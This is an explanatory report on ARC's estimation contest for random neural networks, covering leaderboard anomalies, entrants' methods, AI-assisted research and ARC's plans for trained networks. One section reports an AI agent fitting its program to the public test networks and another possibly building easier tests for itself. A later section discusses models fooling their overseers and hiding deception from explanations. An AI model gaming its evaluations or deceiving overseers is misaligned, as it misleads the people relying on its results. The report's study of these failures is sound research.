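AIcrowd's June rules provide for testing on more networks if the final evaluation leaves entries too close to rank. Any remaining ties are decided by the error across all layers and the computation used, which would hurt entries that estimate only the last layer. One such entry, skye_nygaard's, had an average error of 0.74 over all layers, roughly what an entry would get by answering zero everywhere.

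### From the warm-up to Phase 1

After the warm-up, ARC reported that the best entries seemed to be variants of its own factorised third-order cumulant propagation. These entries fed the cumulant estimates into trained neural networks, which produced the final predictions. ARC knew little more about the entries, because the warm-up had no prize for write-ups.

ARC then made the networks four times deeper for Phase 1. It expected the extra depth to favour entries with a better mechanistic analysis than basic cumulant propagation. Instead, most of the best entries used sampling, which the extra depth had made more accurate while ARC's own method got worse.

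### Two entries disappear

Phase 1 closed on 10 August, and AIcrowd rescored the public leaderboard about a week later. jamesrahenry compared the scores before and after. One entry's score moved by about 3%, and the other 147 stayed within 2%. The two entries that had been at the top, with adjusted scores of 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, were no longer on the leaderboard.

Those scores were hard to believe. The multiplier is never below 0.1, so the first entry's raw error was at most 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Plain sampling would need about 43 million forward passes to match that, and the budget allows only 65,000. According to jamesrahenry, amalgonim had argued that no legitimate method could be so accurate. One of the two entrants reappeared in 32nd place with a different entry, which scored an ordinary 1.34 × 10⁻⁷. jamesrahenry wrote that AIcrowd's rescore had "removed, not explained" the top of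 the leaderboard. An undercount of operations is the most likely explanation, but nobody has confirmed it.

The removal also undermines an earlier inference about the leading entry. trim_qewas had concluded from public figures that the entry was deterministic and did not track cumulants. The leading entry's score was 5.4 times better than the 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ that trim_qewas had projected from oracle tests, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, which matches the score of one of the entries that AIcrowd later removed.

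### The Phase 1 leader

ednacob moved from third place to first. The entry had an adjusted score of 1.845 × 10⁻⁸, used about half of the budget and ran on all 100 networks without failing. ednacob had not published the method by 18 August. The table compares the entry with the best documented ones and with plain sampling.

| Entrant | Main method | Raw error | Adjusted score | Improvement over plain sampling |
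|---|---|---|---|---|
| ednacob | unpublished | 3.63 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.85 × 10⁻⁸ | 35× |
| Team Puffi | Kerdock set and a control variate | 1.89 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.1× |
| kaileh57 | Kerdock set | 2.09 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.69 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.7× |
| ely2sh | Kerdock set without the axes | 2.30 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.08 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0× |
| andrei_bulzan | Kerdock set with analytic corrections | 2.21 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.14 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7× |
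| pranay212 | points from a BCH code, sorted neurons | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.23 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3× |
| mliston | sampling with a learned control variate | 1.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9× |
| Team SOX | sampling with sorted neurons | 2.18 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2× |
| – | plain sampling | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ | 1× |

All the documented entries in the table run the network on thousands of inputs. Their scores are close enough that chance could easily reorder neighbours such as Team Puffi and kaileh57, but ednacob's almost fivefold lead is too large to be due to chance.

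A better fixed set of input points cannot easily explain it either. kaileh57 proved that no set with the same number of points can be much better than the Kerdock set, unless some points have negative weights. Using far more points would have taken more operations than ednacob used. andrei_bulzan tried adding a second, complementary set of directions. This lowered the raw error to 1.40 × 10⁻⁷, but it took 2.47 × 10¹¹ operations, about 91% of the budget, so the adjusted score got worse. ednacob's raw error was almost four times lower than that, with little more than half as many operations.

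The two main remaining possibilities are that ednacob adapted the estimate to each network in a way that others had looked for without success, or that flopscope undercounted the operations. The score did not change when AIcrowd rescored it, which is some evidence against an undercount. In a September post, 504aldo mentioned that the first-placed Phase 1 team had disclosed using Strassen's algorithm, but did not name the team. That could help explain a low operation count, but not the low raw error.

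### Phase 2 and the return of cumulants

The organisers switched to wider, shallower networks to help methods like cumulant propagation, and this had a large effect in Phase 2. The most detailed record comes from 504aldo, who was 10th out of 139 on 10 September, five weeks before submissions closed. The table shows how this entry changed from the starter kit's covariance program to the version 504aldo published.

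| Version | Raw error | Share of budget used | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.35% (charged as 10%) | 3.93 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Third cumulants added | 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ | 49.9% | 2.22 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fourth cumulants rebuilt from covariances | 2.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 49.2% | 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Contributions from old layers compressed | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 36.7% | 7.80 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Strassen's algorithm and faster code | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 25.3% | 5.40 × 10⁻⁹ |

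In Phase 2, using third cumulants reduced the squared error by a factor of 88, compared with the factor of 1.3 that hyojun_kwon had measured on Phase 1 networks. ARC's conjecture about depth implies that this gain should be proportional to the width divided by the depth, and so 8 times larger in Phase 2. It was actually nearly 70 times larger, mainly because the third-order method had done much worse on the deep Phase 1 networks than the conjecture implies.

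The full factorised method would still have needed about four times the budget. A simpler selection of terms from ARC's code reduced this to 83% of the budget. 504aldo then noticed that, from the huge array of third cumulants, the next ReLU uses only κ_iii for each neuron and κ_iij for each pair. Rearranging the calculation around these reduced it to half the budget, with the same result apart from rounding.

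The other large gain in accuracy came from fourth cumulants. 504aldo found that the part the estimator uses is nearly proportional to the covariances between different neurons, so one fitted number per layer is enough to rebuild most of it. This halved the error without adding computation. 504aldo does not know why the relationship holds. Later reductions in computation came partly from the third cumulants. Each layer's contribution to them concentrates in fewer directions as it passes through the network, so the program kept old contributions in a shared set of 384 directions, and the oldest in 224.

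marius_binner was in first place on 10 September, with a raw error of 1.71 × 10⁻⁸ and 15.8% of the budget. This gives an adjusted score of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, half of 504aldo's. Team Puffi, suliman_tadros and J2W were also near the top, using 15% to 16% of the budget. None of them had published a Phase 2 method by then. 504aldo estimated that an estimator like the published one could not get below about 1.94 × 10⁻⁸ even with perfect arithmetic, so marius_binner's program must use some information that 504aldo's lacks.

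The leaders almost certainly analysed the weights. A plain sampler with 15.8% of the budget can run the network about 10,400 times, but it would need about 4.7 million runs to match marius_binner's raw error. In Phase 1 the Kerdock set saved only a factor of 2.3. Mixing sampling with analysis had lost most of its value. In late August, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* reported a score of 3.04 × 10⁻⁷ for its mixture, 56 times worse than 504aldo's score two weeks later. 504aldo calculated that sampling could improve the third-order estimate only if the sampling variance fell by a factor of at least 33, and the best available control variate reduced it by a factor of only 1.5.

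### Whether the new networks favoured ARC's approach

The organisers changed the networks after sampling beat the kind of method ARC prefers, and said openly that they wanted to help that kind of method. One could fairly object that this biased the test in its favour.

The change makes sense because ARC is paying for better mechanistic estimates, and another round on narrow, deep networks would probably have produced more refinements of sampling. ARC had said on 2 June, before there were any results, that it expected to change the width and depth in later rounds. Its first change made the problem harder for its own algorithms. Sampling was still allowed in Phase 2, and samplers could run about as many forward passes as before.

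The objection is stronger against using Phase 2 as evidence that mechanistic methods are better in general. ARC had predicted that the best algorithms for the contest would avoid sampling, and AIcrowd wrote of this that "the leaderboard will decide". The prediction failed in Phase 1, at least among the documented entries. Phase 2 cannot reverse that result, because it used networks on which ARC had good reason to expect a win. Hilton had already reported in May that ARC's estimates beat sampling on wide networks. Phase 2 newly showed how large the advantage can be at 16 layers, and that entrants could obtain it within the budget.

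The matching sampling principle is supposed to hold for networks of any shape, so the Phase 1 networks are still the more important test of ARC's theory. On those networks, every documented entry that avoided sampling scored worse than plain sampling. The closest was jamesrahenry's calibrated estimator, at 9.97 × 10⁻⁷.

### How ARC judges the algorithmic prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awards the prize for the best algorithmic contribution at its own discretion. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC will probably start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries. It will then choose the entry whose new mechanistic ideas brought the largest improvement over known methods. Each write-up must describe one graded entry, and ARC may skip write-ups that state dubious claims too confidently.

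ARC gives less credit for heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, careful performance optimisation and AI-written code that nobody can follow. A sampling method can still interest ARC if it relies on an interesting fact about the network's structure, and AI-written code is welcome if people can decipher it.

In Phase 1 these preferences conflicted with the plan to read the highest-scoring entries first. Team Puffi's SSC is much closer to what ARC wants than the team's Kerdock entry, but it scored far worse. In Phase 2 a mechanistic entry could also score well, which is another practical reason for the wider networks.

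ARC might not value 504aldo's improvements in proportion to their effect on the score. After adding third cumulants, 504aldo improved the score by a further factor of 4.1. Rebuilding the fourth cumulants contributed a factor of 2.0, and is the kind of idea the prize is for. Strassen's algorithm and faster code contributed a factor of about 1.4, which ARC would largely discount. The rebuilding uses a fitted constant for each of the 16 layers, but these are not finely tuned, since 504aldo found that raising or lowering all of them by 10% increased the error by at most 2.3%.

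### Who published

Most of what outsiders know about the entries comes from people who were not at the top. By 18 August, jamesrahenry had gone through 67 forum topics. Team Puffi had the best valid entry with a public write-up, but at least eight undocumented entries seem to have scored better, not counting the two that AIcrowd removed. mliston's invalid entry, which scored slightly better than Team Puffi's, was in 11th place before the removal.

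Entrants had good reasons not to publish their methods. The score prizes depend only on the score, and publishing after Phase 1 helped rivals in Phase 2. The Alignment Research Center also accepted write-ups by private email, so some entrants who didn't publish may have explained their methods to the judges. 504aldo published code in September after giving up on catching the leaders. Another participant soon counted 13 identical submissions from other accounts, and 504aldo saw scores between 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ and 5.2 × 10⁻⁹ that looked like versions of the same program that used less compute. A method can therefore be common on a leaderboard simply because its code is public.

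AIcrowd said that the best Phase 1 methods were mostly variations on sampling. It holds the code of every entry, so it may have based this on more than the published entries, but it did not say how many unpublished entries anyone had examined.

The write-ups report many failed experiments as well as successes. 504aldo listed 25 failures, violeta 69 and trim_qewas 54. But a failure shows only that the version the entrant tried didn't work. For example, 504aldo argued that compressing the published program's representation could not cut its computation to 15% of the budget without losing accuracy. At the time, several leaders were using about that much computation and making smaller errors.

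Some of the missing methods should become public with the results, since winners have to release their code. Under AIcrowd's rules, a team that refuses forfeits the prize to the next eligible team.

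## What AI models contributed

ARC encouraged entrants to use large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as Claude and GPT that write text and code, as much as they liked. This was one of its reasons for running the contest. ARC wrote in its announcement that progress on some of its core problems now looked possible by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics", which means making a change, measuring the score and keeping the change if the score improves. Models were rapidly getting better at this kind of work. AIcrowd described the contest as partly a test of how far this approach to research could go.

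ARC also wanted to learn from the entries, since a program that scores well for reasons nobody can identify would not help it much with trained networks. Shortly before the launch, Hilton wrote in a forum comment that ARC suspected it could extract useful insights from any algorithm with a very low error for its budget, and that a contest would test this. ARC did not know whether it could draw general lessons from entries written mainly by models, but thought the experiment worthwhile.

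The rules do not require entrants to understand their code. But for the algorithmic prize, the Alignment Research Center asks them to disclose how much of the code and text a model produced, and to label any explanation they have not checked. It suggests wording such as "the LLM gave this explanation, which we did not validate".

### How entrants worked

In a blog post after Phase 1, jamesrahenry wrote that nearly every write-up from the final week disclosed that AI agents had run most of the experiments, while a person had directed and audited them. Much less is known about entrants who published nothing. One write-up that jamesrahenry cites reports that 864 of 1,405 graded entries scored better than its own, and almost all of those 864 were undocumented. After the warm-up, Hilton could say only that many of the best entries seemed to have had help from models.

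andrei_bulzan went further than most. According to jamesrahenry, the 82-page report on andrei_bulzan's entry mentions "billions of tokens" (the word fragments that models read and write) and says, "I have not touched one line in Visual Studio Code", a program for editing code. andrei_bulzan wondered whether the human role had been that of an orchestrator or a "curious sidekick", and guessed that it was drifting toward the sidekick.

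The report's illustrations took more human effort. In *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, Bulzan describes throwing away GPT-5.6's first attempt at the opening figures, then building them up from a single simple drawing. Bulzan advised writing the prompts by hand because "slop begets more slop".

keenanpepper lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a co-author of the write-up on the learned, sampling-free estimator. In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, keenanpepper reports directing the research and making the decisions, while Opus 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, did much of the coding, analysis and drafting. Opus 5 also produced the measurements showing that the attention component was useless. The models had helped keenanpepper develop this part, and one of them then helped to expose it, but only after the entry was final.

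The entrant violeta left almost all of the research, ideas and experiments to models. In the warm-up, violeta ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a loop to improve an estimator. In July, violeta put Fable in charge of a group of GPT agents and had it generate ideas. Sol, a newer OpenAI model, allowed much more use for the same subscription price, but violeta could not remember Sol finding any significant improvement on its own. This comparison is one person's impression from a single project, and it isn't a fair test of which model was better because the models had different jobs and started from different versions of the program.

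In Phase 2, 504aldo had Claude write every line of the estimator and the log of findings. 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit.

### Test-fitting, stalled loops and a faulty formula

The best-documented failure happened in violeta's warm-up project. The score improved suddenly, so violeta became suspicious and asked a second model to check GPT-5.5's work. The check showed that GPT-5.5 had fitted the program to the public test networks. violeta then forbade this and gave the agents a standard procedure for checking the estimator.

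Fable also started generating its own test networks in Phase 1. violeta could not tell whether they were meant for collecting raw activations, which would have been legitimate, or for giving Fable an easier test to pass. From then on, the agents could use such networks only to collect activations, and had to measure every score with a separate evaluator.

ARC's final run on new networks protects the prizes from this kind of fitting. Before then, fitting can still misdirect an entrant's own research, because a loop that selects changes using a misleading score will keep the wrong ones and build on them.

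A loop can go wrong even when its score is accurate. andrei_bulzan warned that such loops stall in local minima, where every small change worsens the score even though a very different program would do better. Loops working on cumulant propagation are prone to this. In trim_qewas's oracle tests, correcting the variances alone made the estimate worse, while correcting all the means and covariances together made it much better. A loop that tried one correction at a time would have rejected the variance correction and might never have reached the combination that worked.

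violeta also published a log of 69 research directions that had failed, with the measurements behind each verdict. For example, one group of control variates would have had to explain about 40% of the variance in the final error to matter near the top of the leaderboard, and explained about 0.5%. Claude wrote this part of the write-up, and it includes a warning about a mistake in the project's own checks.

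The mistake concerned the difference between random error, which averages out over repeated runs, and bias, which does not. Write σ² for the variance of one run and b for the bias. The mean squared error of a single run is M₁, and that of the average of three runs is M₃:

M₁ = b² + σ², and M₃ = b² + σ²/3.

Three of the project's programs reported M₃ as the squared bias. An estimator with no bias at all would therefore have appeared to have a squared bias of σ²/3. The correct formula is

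b² = (3M₃ − M₁)/2.

At least one method had failed its test for bias because of this, although the corrected figure was consistent with zero. The raw measurements were right, and Claude wrote that readers should recalculate any figure in the log before relying on it.

The same project tested an assumption that other entrants had relied on, that doubling a sampler's runs always halves its squared error. violeta's program combined sampling with approximations in the early layers, so its error might have levelled off as runs increased. The project measured the error at three sample sizes, fitted three formulas and wrote down what each predicted for 32,768 runs. The formula with no levelling off predicted 7.7 × 10⁻⁷, and the other two predicted 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 9.8 × 10⁻⁷. The result was 7.1 × 10⁻⁷, so there was no sign of levelling off.

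### Whether people can reuse the results

504aldo's shortcut for rebuilding fourth cumulants from covariances is probably the strongest example of a reusable idea. People can reuse it on similar random networks, but without an explanation of why it works, nobody can predict where it will fail. 504aldo's account does not separate the entrant's ideas from Claude's, so it does not show what Claude would have found alone.

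ARC has not said publicly what it has learned from the entries. Reading them is a large job. In the thread about Bulzan's report, AIcrowd's Sharada Mohanty wrote that models had clearly written most of the text in many Phase 1 write-ups. Mohanty, who was not judging the prizes, did not object to this in principle, but thought that the vast majority would have benefited from a few more hours of human work. Cipo, of Team Puffi, had struggled to read reports of 20 to 50 pages and suggested a 10-page limit. Cipo admitted relying on models too, and asked for less model-written text on the forum.

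jamesrahenry used a model to help digest the write-ups for the Phase 1 survey, which invited the entrants to correct any mistakes. AIcrowd used AI agents as well, to examine Phase 2 entries that its automated checks had flagged. Models have made experiments and long reports much cheaper to produce, so the slow part for ARC may now be working out which of the results are both true and interesting.

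The contest cannot show how much the models improved the results, because it had no comparison group working without them. jamesrahenry doubts the contest would have been nearly as lively without their help, which is plausible but untested.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study outside the contest, compared AI agents with human researchers. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, were asked to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They searched the literature, proposed training methods and revised them repeatedly to raise scores on publicly available safety tests. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours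 each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

That supports ARC's view that models are good at improving a measured score. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a safety test the agents had not trained against, so the agents had not merely fitted them to the original tests. But eight hours is a short time for a research project, and the comparison measured only how well the methods worked. ARC also wants to know why a method works, so that it can adapt the method to a different problem.

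### Why so many entries used the same construction

At least four teams built the full Kerdock set in Phase 1, and others used most of it. In the blog post, jamesrahenry took this as a sign that "the structure was there to be found". andrei_bulzan suggested that the models might have caused some of the agreement. If many entrants ask the same few models how to spread points evenly over a sphere, they are likely to get similar answers.

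The theorems by kaileh57 and ely2sh partly support the mathematical explanation. They show that hardly any fixed set of that size could do better, so a team that tested enough sets would probably have ended up with this one. But the theorems do not explain why so many teams thought of trying it, and kaileh57 finished the proof only after submitting the entry.

Entrants commonly credited the set's exactness for polynomials, which ely2sh found to be mostly irrelevant. Teams working separately are less likely to arrive at the same mistaken explanation than at the same correct answer. A shared source would explain the overlap more easily, but that source could just as well have been the existing literature on evenly spread points as the models.

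Entrants also learned from each other. skye_nygaard submitted a Kerdock entry on 29 July and dated the write-up 3 August, a week before Phase 1 closed, so some later teams may have seen it. nitiz_khanal openly built on Team SOX's technique of sorting neurons, as pranay212 had.

Some other cases of agreement are easier to explain. The best warm-up entries resembled ARC's third-order algorithm, and violeta had told GPT-5.5 to start from ARC's paper, so at least one entrant got the method from a shared source. The agreement on the correction factor of 0.992 does not require a shared source, because careful fits to the same kind of network should agree whether a person or an AI model runs them.

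The entrants' saved conversations with their models would be the most useful evidence of whether a person or a model first proposed the Kerdock set, and whether either had already read about it on the forum. Researchers could also give the original problem to several models many times, without internet access, and compare the suggestions with those of mathematicians working without models.

Changing the width would also help. At width 300, for example, the Kerdock construction is unavailable because no three bases can be mutually unbiased. If one basis is the coordinate axes, every direction in a basis unbiased to it has coordinates of 1/√n or −1/√n, where n is the width. The cosine between two such directions is a whole number divided by n, so it can equal 1/√n only if √n is a whole number, which √300 is not. If teams using different models, and teams using none, still chose the same set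 of points, the mathematics would be the more likely reason.

### ARC changes its own priorities

Hilton had expected AI to become very good at formal problems before it could do most other intellectual work. Around 2025, Hilton forecast that vastly superhuman mathematical AI was a serious possibility within four to eight years. About a year later, in the essay *The future of human mathematics*, Hilton wrote that this forecast had, if anything, underestimated the pace. By then, Hilton thought superhuman AI was likely before the end of the decade for purely formal tasks such as proving theorems.

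ARC nevertheless kept working on its stronger version of the matching sampling principle until an OpenAI model found the counterexample. Hilton and colleagues, in their note of 4 December, called this a strategic mistake even given what they knew when they started, because AI systems would "predictably" have had a good chance of solving such a problem soon. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for systems that are even better at technical problems.

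This was a judgement about how ARC's researchers should spend their time, and it concerned a conjecture separate from the contest. The contest already has a similar division of work: entrants use models to try to lower a measured error, and ARC's researchers decide which ideas matter.

ARC also chose not to spend much time explaining the counterexample. After checking the argument, its researchers published a short technical summary written by GPT-6 Astra instead of a full presentation. The summary contains enough detail for the same model to reconstruct a counterexample.

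## Whether methods for random networks extend to trained ones

The contest's networks are untrained, but ARC's goal is to make estimates about trained ones. Hilton compares extending methods from untrained to trained networks with a proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for a number t, it also holds for t + 1. In ARC's version, t is the number of training steps. The base case is a network at initialisation, when its weights are random. The inductive step would take an estimator that works after t training steps and update it to work after one more.

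ARC has solved part of the base case, for wide networks that are not too deep. It does not yet have an inductive step, which Hilton expects to be much more difficult. ARC's algorithms track only the lowest-order departures from a normal distribution, but in a trained network particular higher-order ones can matter much more. Hilton suspects that the estimator would need "advice" about which ones to track, and that each training step would come with a small update to the advice. This advice is the explanation π in the matching sampling principle, and π is empty for random networks.

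The analogy is weak in one respect, because a proved statement stays exactly true at every step while an estimate is only approximate. Training can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and the advice might become slightly less accurate at each one. In cumulant propagation, small errors built up over just 32 layers, so updating the advice accurately for a single step would not be enough.

Neyman and colleagues state the goal more precisely in their train-and-explain version of the principle. They treat training as an algorithm that turns a random seed into weights. The seed determines the initial weights and the training data used at each step. They conjecture that every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm, which turns the same seed into an explanation with a similar amount of computation. Given that explanation, the estimator must do at least as well as sampling, on average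 over seeds.

The explaining algorithm can record facts that cannot be determined from the finished weights. Suppose a training algorithm generates many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network's high average is mostly luck, and nothing in its structure explains it, but the explaining algorithm can record how the network was chosen. The estimator cannot check this record. Neyman and colleagues accept this because a solution would guarantee accurate estimates from explanations that the explaining algorithm produces.

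### The pipeline and its missing parts

Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center described the whole plan in June 2026, in *A Mike's-Eye View*:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it.
2. Convert the structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Use the estimator, with a description of the likely inputs, to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
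4. Train the model to make that estimate smaller.

ARC has demonstrated the last two steps only in simple settings. It estimated rare events in random networks, and in its one training experiment it taught a small network to imitate a random one. Wu and colleagues suggest that this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training because the algorithm has good guarantees only for random networks, and the small network stopped being random as it learned. They also cite Fischer and others, who in 2022 used covariance propagation to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

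The first two steps are the least developed. ARC's best guess is that advice should be a kind of compression. Winer uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, plus a random seed, can reproduce all its weights. But an estimator would have to repeat the training to use that description. Winer therefore suggests a series of descriptions, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

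Hilton describes a related idea, in which the advice specifies a structured distribution of weights and the actual weights look like a typical random draw from it. For example, if training had made two halves of a layer identical, the advice could specify this, and the estimator would treat only one half as random. Hilton doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a network might put its weights through a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and then behave according to the result. The estimator would need a compressed description of that result, and compressing the weights might not help.

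Cryptography gives a reason to monitor training instead of analysing only the finished network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method can extract more from its code than from running it. In the worst case, a network's weights could be scrambled this way, and analysing them would be hopeless. Winer hopes to avoid this problem by recording each piece of structure as it forms during training.

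The third step also needs a description of real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. Developers have to learn from examples how often people ask for homework help, because nobody can deduce it. ARC accepts sampling here because nothing has optimised the outside world to look good to developers. Training does optimise a model to look good to them, and the model may do so by fooling them.

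Examples can be more useful for describing the inputs than for testing the model directly. Suppose x is normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and developers want to estimate the average of ReLU(x) from T examples. If the true mean is 0, averaging the T outputs gives an expected squared error of about 0.34/T. Developers could instead estimate the mean of x from the examples and calculate the average output for a normal distribution with that mean. The estimated mean has variance 1/T, and an error of δ in it changes the answer by about δ/2, so the expected squared error is about 0.25/T. For the probability that x exceeds 3, estimating the mean first reduces the squared error by a factor of about 69.

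This depends on knowing that x is normal. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on realistic data, although its researchers now see the problem as a series of bounded technical questions. Winer thinks deciding what behaviour the training should reward is an even more neglected part of the agenda. An AI that merely persuades its user that the world has improved could get the same rating as one that improves it.

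### Two-layer networks with a trained second layer

In November 2025, Neyman and colleagues reported partial results from ARC's first serious attempt at trained networks. The network has normally distributed inputs, a single very wide hidden layer, and one output, which also goes through an activation function. The first layer's weights stay random, and gradient descent trains only the second layer. ARC wanted an estimator that would work for any second-layer weights, given suitable advice, and an algorithm to produce that advice during training.

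Neyman and colleagues do not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the largest cumulants may no longer be the low-order ones. Let f(x) be the weighted sum that enters the output neuron. With random weights, f is close to normal. Training can give it a very different shape, such as the product of four inputs:

f(x) = x₁x₂x₃x₄.

This has mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant 0, just like a standard normal variable. An estimator that tracks only three orders would therefore put the average after a final ReLU at 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The true average is half the average size of the product. The average size of each input is √(2/π), which gives

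½ × (√(2/π))⁴ = 2/π² ≈ 0.203.

The estimate is almost twice the true value because the fourth cumulant is 78 for this product and 0 for a normal variable.

ARC's alternative is to describe f by its Hermite expansion in the inputs. The coefficients of degree k form an array T_k with k indices. For the product of four inputs, only T₄ contains anything other than zeros. It has 24 entries equal to 1, one for each order of the indices 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each cumulant of f is a sum over ways of multiplying copies of these arrays together and adding up over shared indices. The variance uses two copies:

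Var(f) = Σ_k (1/k!) × (sum of the squared entries of T_k),

where k starts at 1. In the example this is 24/4! = 1, as it should be.

The estimator receives the arrays as advice, and ARC believes that an algorithm can learn them alongside gradient descent. The hidden layer must be so wide partly because the arrays are large and the advice can be at most a constant multiple of the size of the weights. With 256 inputs, T₄ alone has about 183 million distinct entries.

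For higher cumulants, the sum has infinitely many terms. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the sum can be approximated by brute force in the time available. For hidden layers that are only large, ARC was still looking for an efficient way to calculate the terms and recognise which ones it could ignore. Neyman and colleagues thought the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice because of its complexity. They also called the setting "ultimately a fairly narrow" one. The first layer is not trained, so the method does not yet need to handle structure passed from one trained layer to another.

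### Very small trained networks

ARC has also studied fully trained networks, made as small as possible. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Its researchers spent most of their time on recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read the sequence one number at a time and reuse the same weights at each step.

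The smallest network ARC studied has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. It gives the wrong answer for about 1 in 13,000 inputs. ARC explained this by dividing the plane of possible inputs into wedges, with the network linear in each one. The correct boundary between the two answers is the line where the inputs are equal. In two of the wedges, the network multiplies the inputs by coefficients that differ by about one part in 2,048. This tilts its boundary slightly, so it gives the wrong answer in a thin sliver that covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000. ARC calculated the error rate in a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

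The number of such regions grows exponentially with depth. For a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched sampling. It could not do the same for the 432-parameter network, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. One approximately stores the largest number that came before the latest one. But most of the other neurons have dense connections, and the small errors in the approximate descriptions add up.

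In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) wrote that explaining the AlgZoo networks would still be "a huge milestone". A commenter replied that they had calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter network exactly from its weights. The figure matches a sampled estimate to six decimal places, and the reported difference is exactly zero. An independent sample of any ordinary size would differ slightly by chance, so the two figures may come from the same inputs. The code is private, and the claim does not address ARC's challenge of matching sampling for a given amount of computation.

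### Whether trained networks are random networks with added structure

When ARC announced the contest on the forum LessWrong, readers asked what justified its focus on random networks. ARC's researchers replied that starting with random networks was a judgement call, and that their evidence for the underlying conjecture was mainly examples where it seemed to hold, a lack of compelling counterexamples and philosophical reasoning.

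ARC also argued that trained networks keep all the disorder of random ones and add structure to it. People who study the inner workings of a trained network can often explain part of how it produces a behaviour, but the rest of the mechanism looks like a mess. They can't tell whether the messy part is unimportant or produces most of the behaviour. Good methods for disorder would let them account for that part and concentrate on what training had added. ARC made an exception for networks trained for so long that they settle into a very simple algorithm.

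One reader doubted that the errors in trained networks would look like random noise. They expected the errors to contain structure that could cause more adversarial behaviour but could also help an estimator, and asked whether ARC could still treat the errors as normally distributed with a few higher cumulants added. ARC's work on two-layer networks supports this doubt, since training can make high-order cumulants important there. The doubt is a good reason not to expect the contest's algorithms to work unchanged on trained networks, but it is a weaker objection to ARC's overall plan, in which advice is supposed to describe such structure.

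ARC also had a practical reason for starting with random networks. If no good methods exist for them, its researchers want to find out early and give up on the project. The results on the deep networks of Phase 1 were the closest thing to evidence that no such methods exist, but sampling-free methods then did very well on the wider networks of Phase 2.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), by a former ARC researcher, gives the most detailed criticism of the later steps. Some regularities have no deeper explanation, such as the fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in text, so an explanation of a language model has to include them as assumptions. Matolcsi asked what would prevent the explanation from also including the assumption that the model behaves well whenever people test it, which would hide any deception. An explanation of limited size would also require a way to choose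 which behaviours to cover.

In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post, Christiano answered that ARC's plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system and to take only facts about the outside data as given. It prefers simple facts, such as the one about "Obama", to facts like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also no longer plans to choose which behaviours to explain. A network with a trillion parameters would have one explanation of roughly the same size, good enough for typical questions, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by using more computation.

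This answer makes the plan more ambitious and easier to refute. For example, Christiano expects a mechanistic estimator to predict how much losing the queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than playing a set of games would. ARC has not yet explained any network that could test the answer. Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks a failure could well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

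### Why the contest did not use trained networks

Readers of the announcement also asked for a contest on trained networks. ARC said it might consider one but saw a difficulty. The organisers would have to specify a training procedure so that they could produce new networks for the final test. Entrants could then use that procedure to train many similar networks, measure their average outputs, and fit a model that predicts the average from the weights. They would do nearly all of this work in advance, so it would not count towards the budget.

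The rules also allowed fitted predictors for random networks, but they did not beat sampling in Phase 1. Pepper's learned estimator had a raw error 23 times that of plain sampling. Fitted predictors could do much better on trained networks, because training makes networks more alike. If the organisers trained every network to output 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest, the average outputs would all be close to 0.5. An entrant could guess 0.5 without reading any weights, and a fitted model might predict much of the remaining variation. A mechanistic method would have to be extremely accurate to beat the fitted model.

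One reader had already trained a model to recover strings that small ReLU networks had memorised. The model was faster than sampling but slower than GCG, an existing search method. The reader agreed that fitted models could win such a contest unless the contest required very precise answers.

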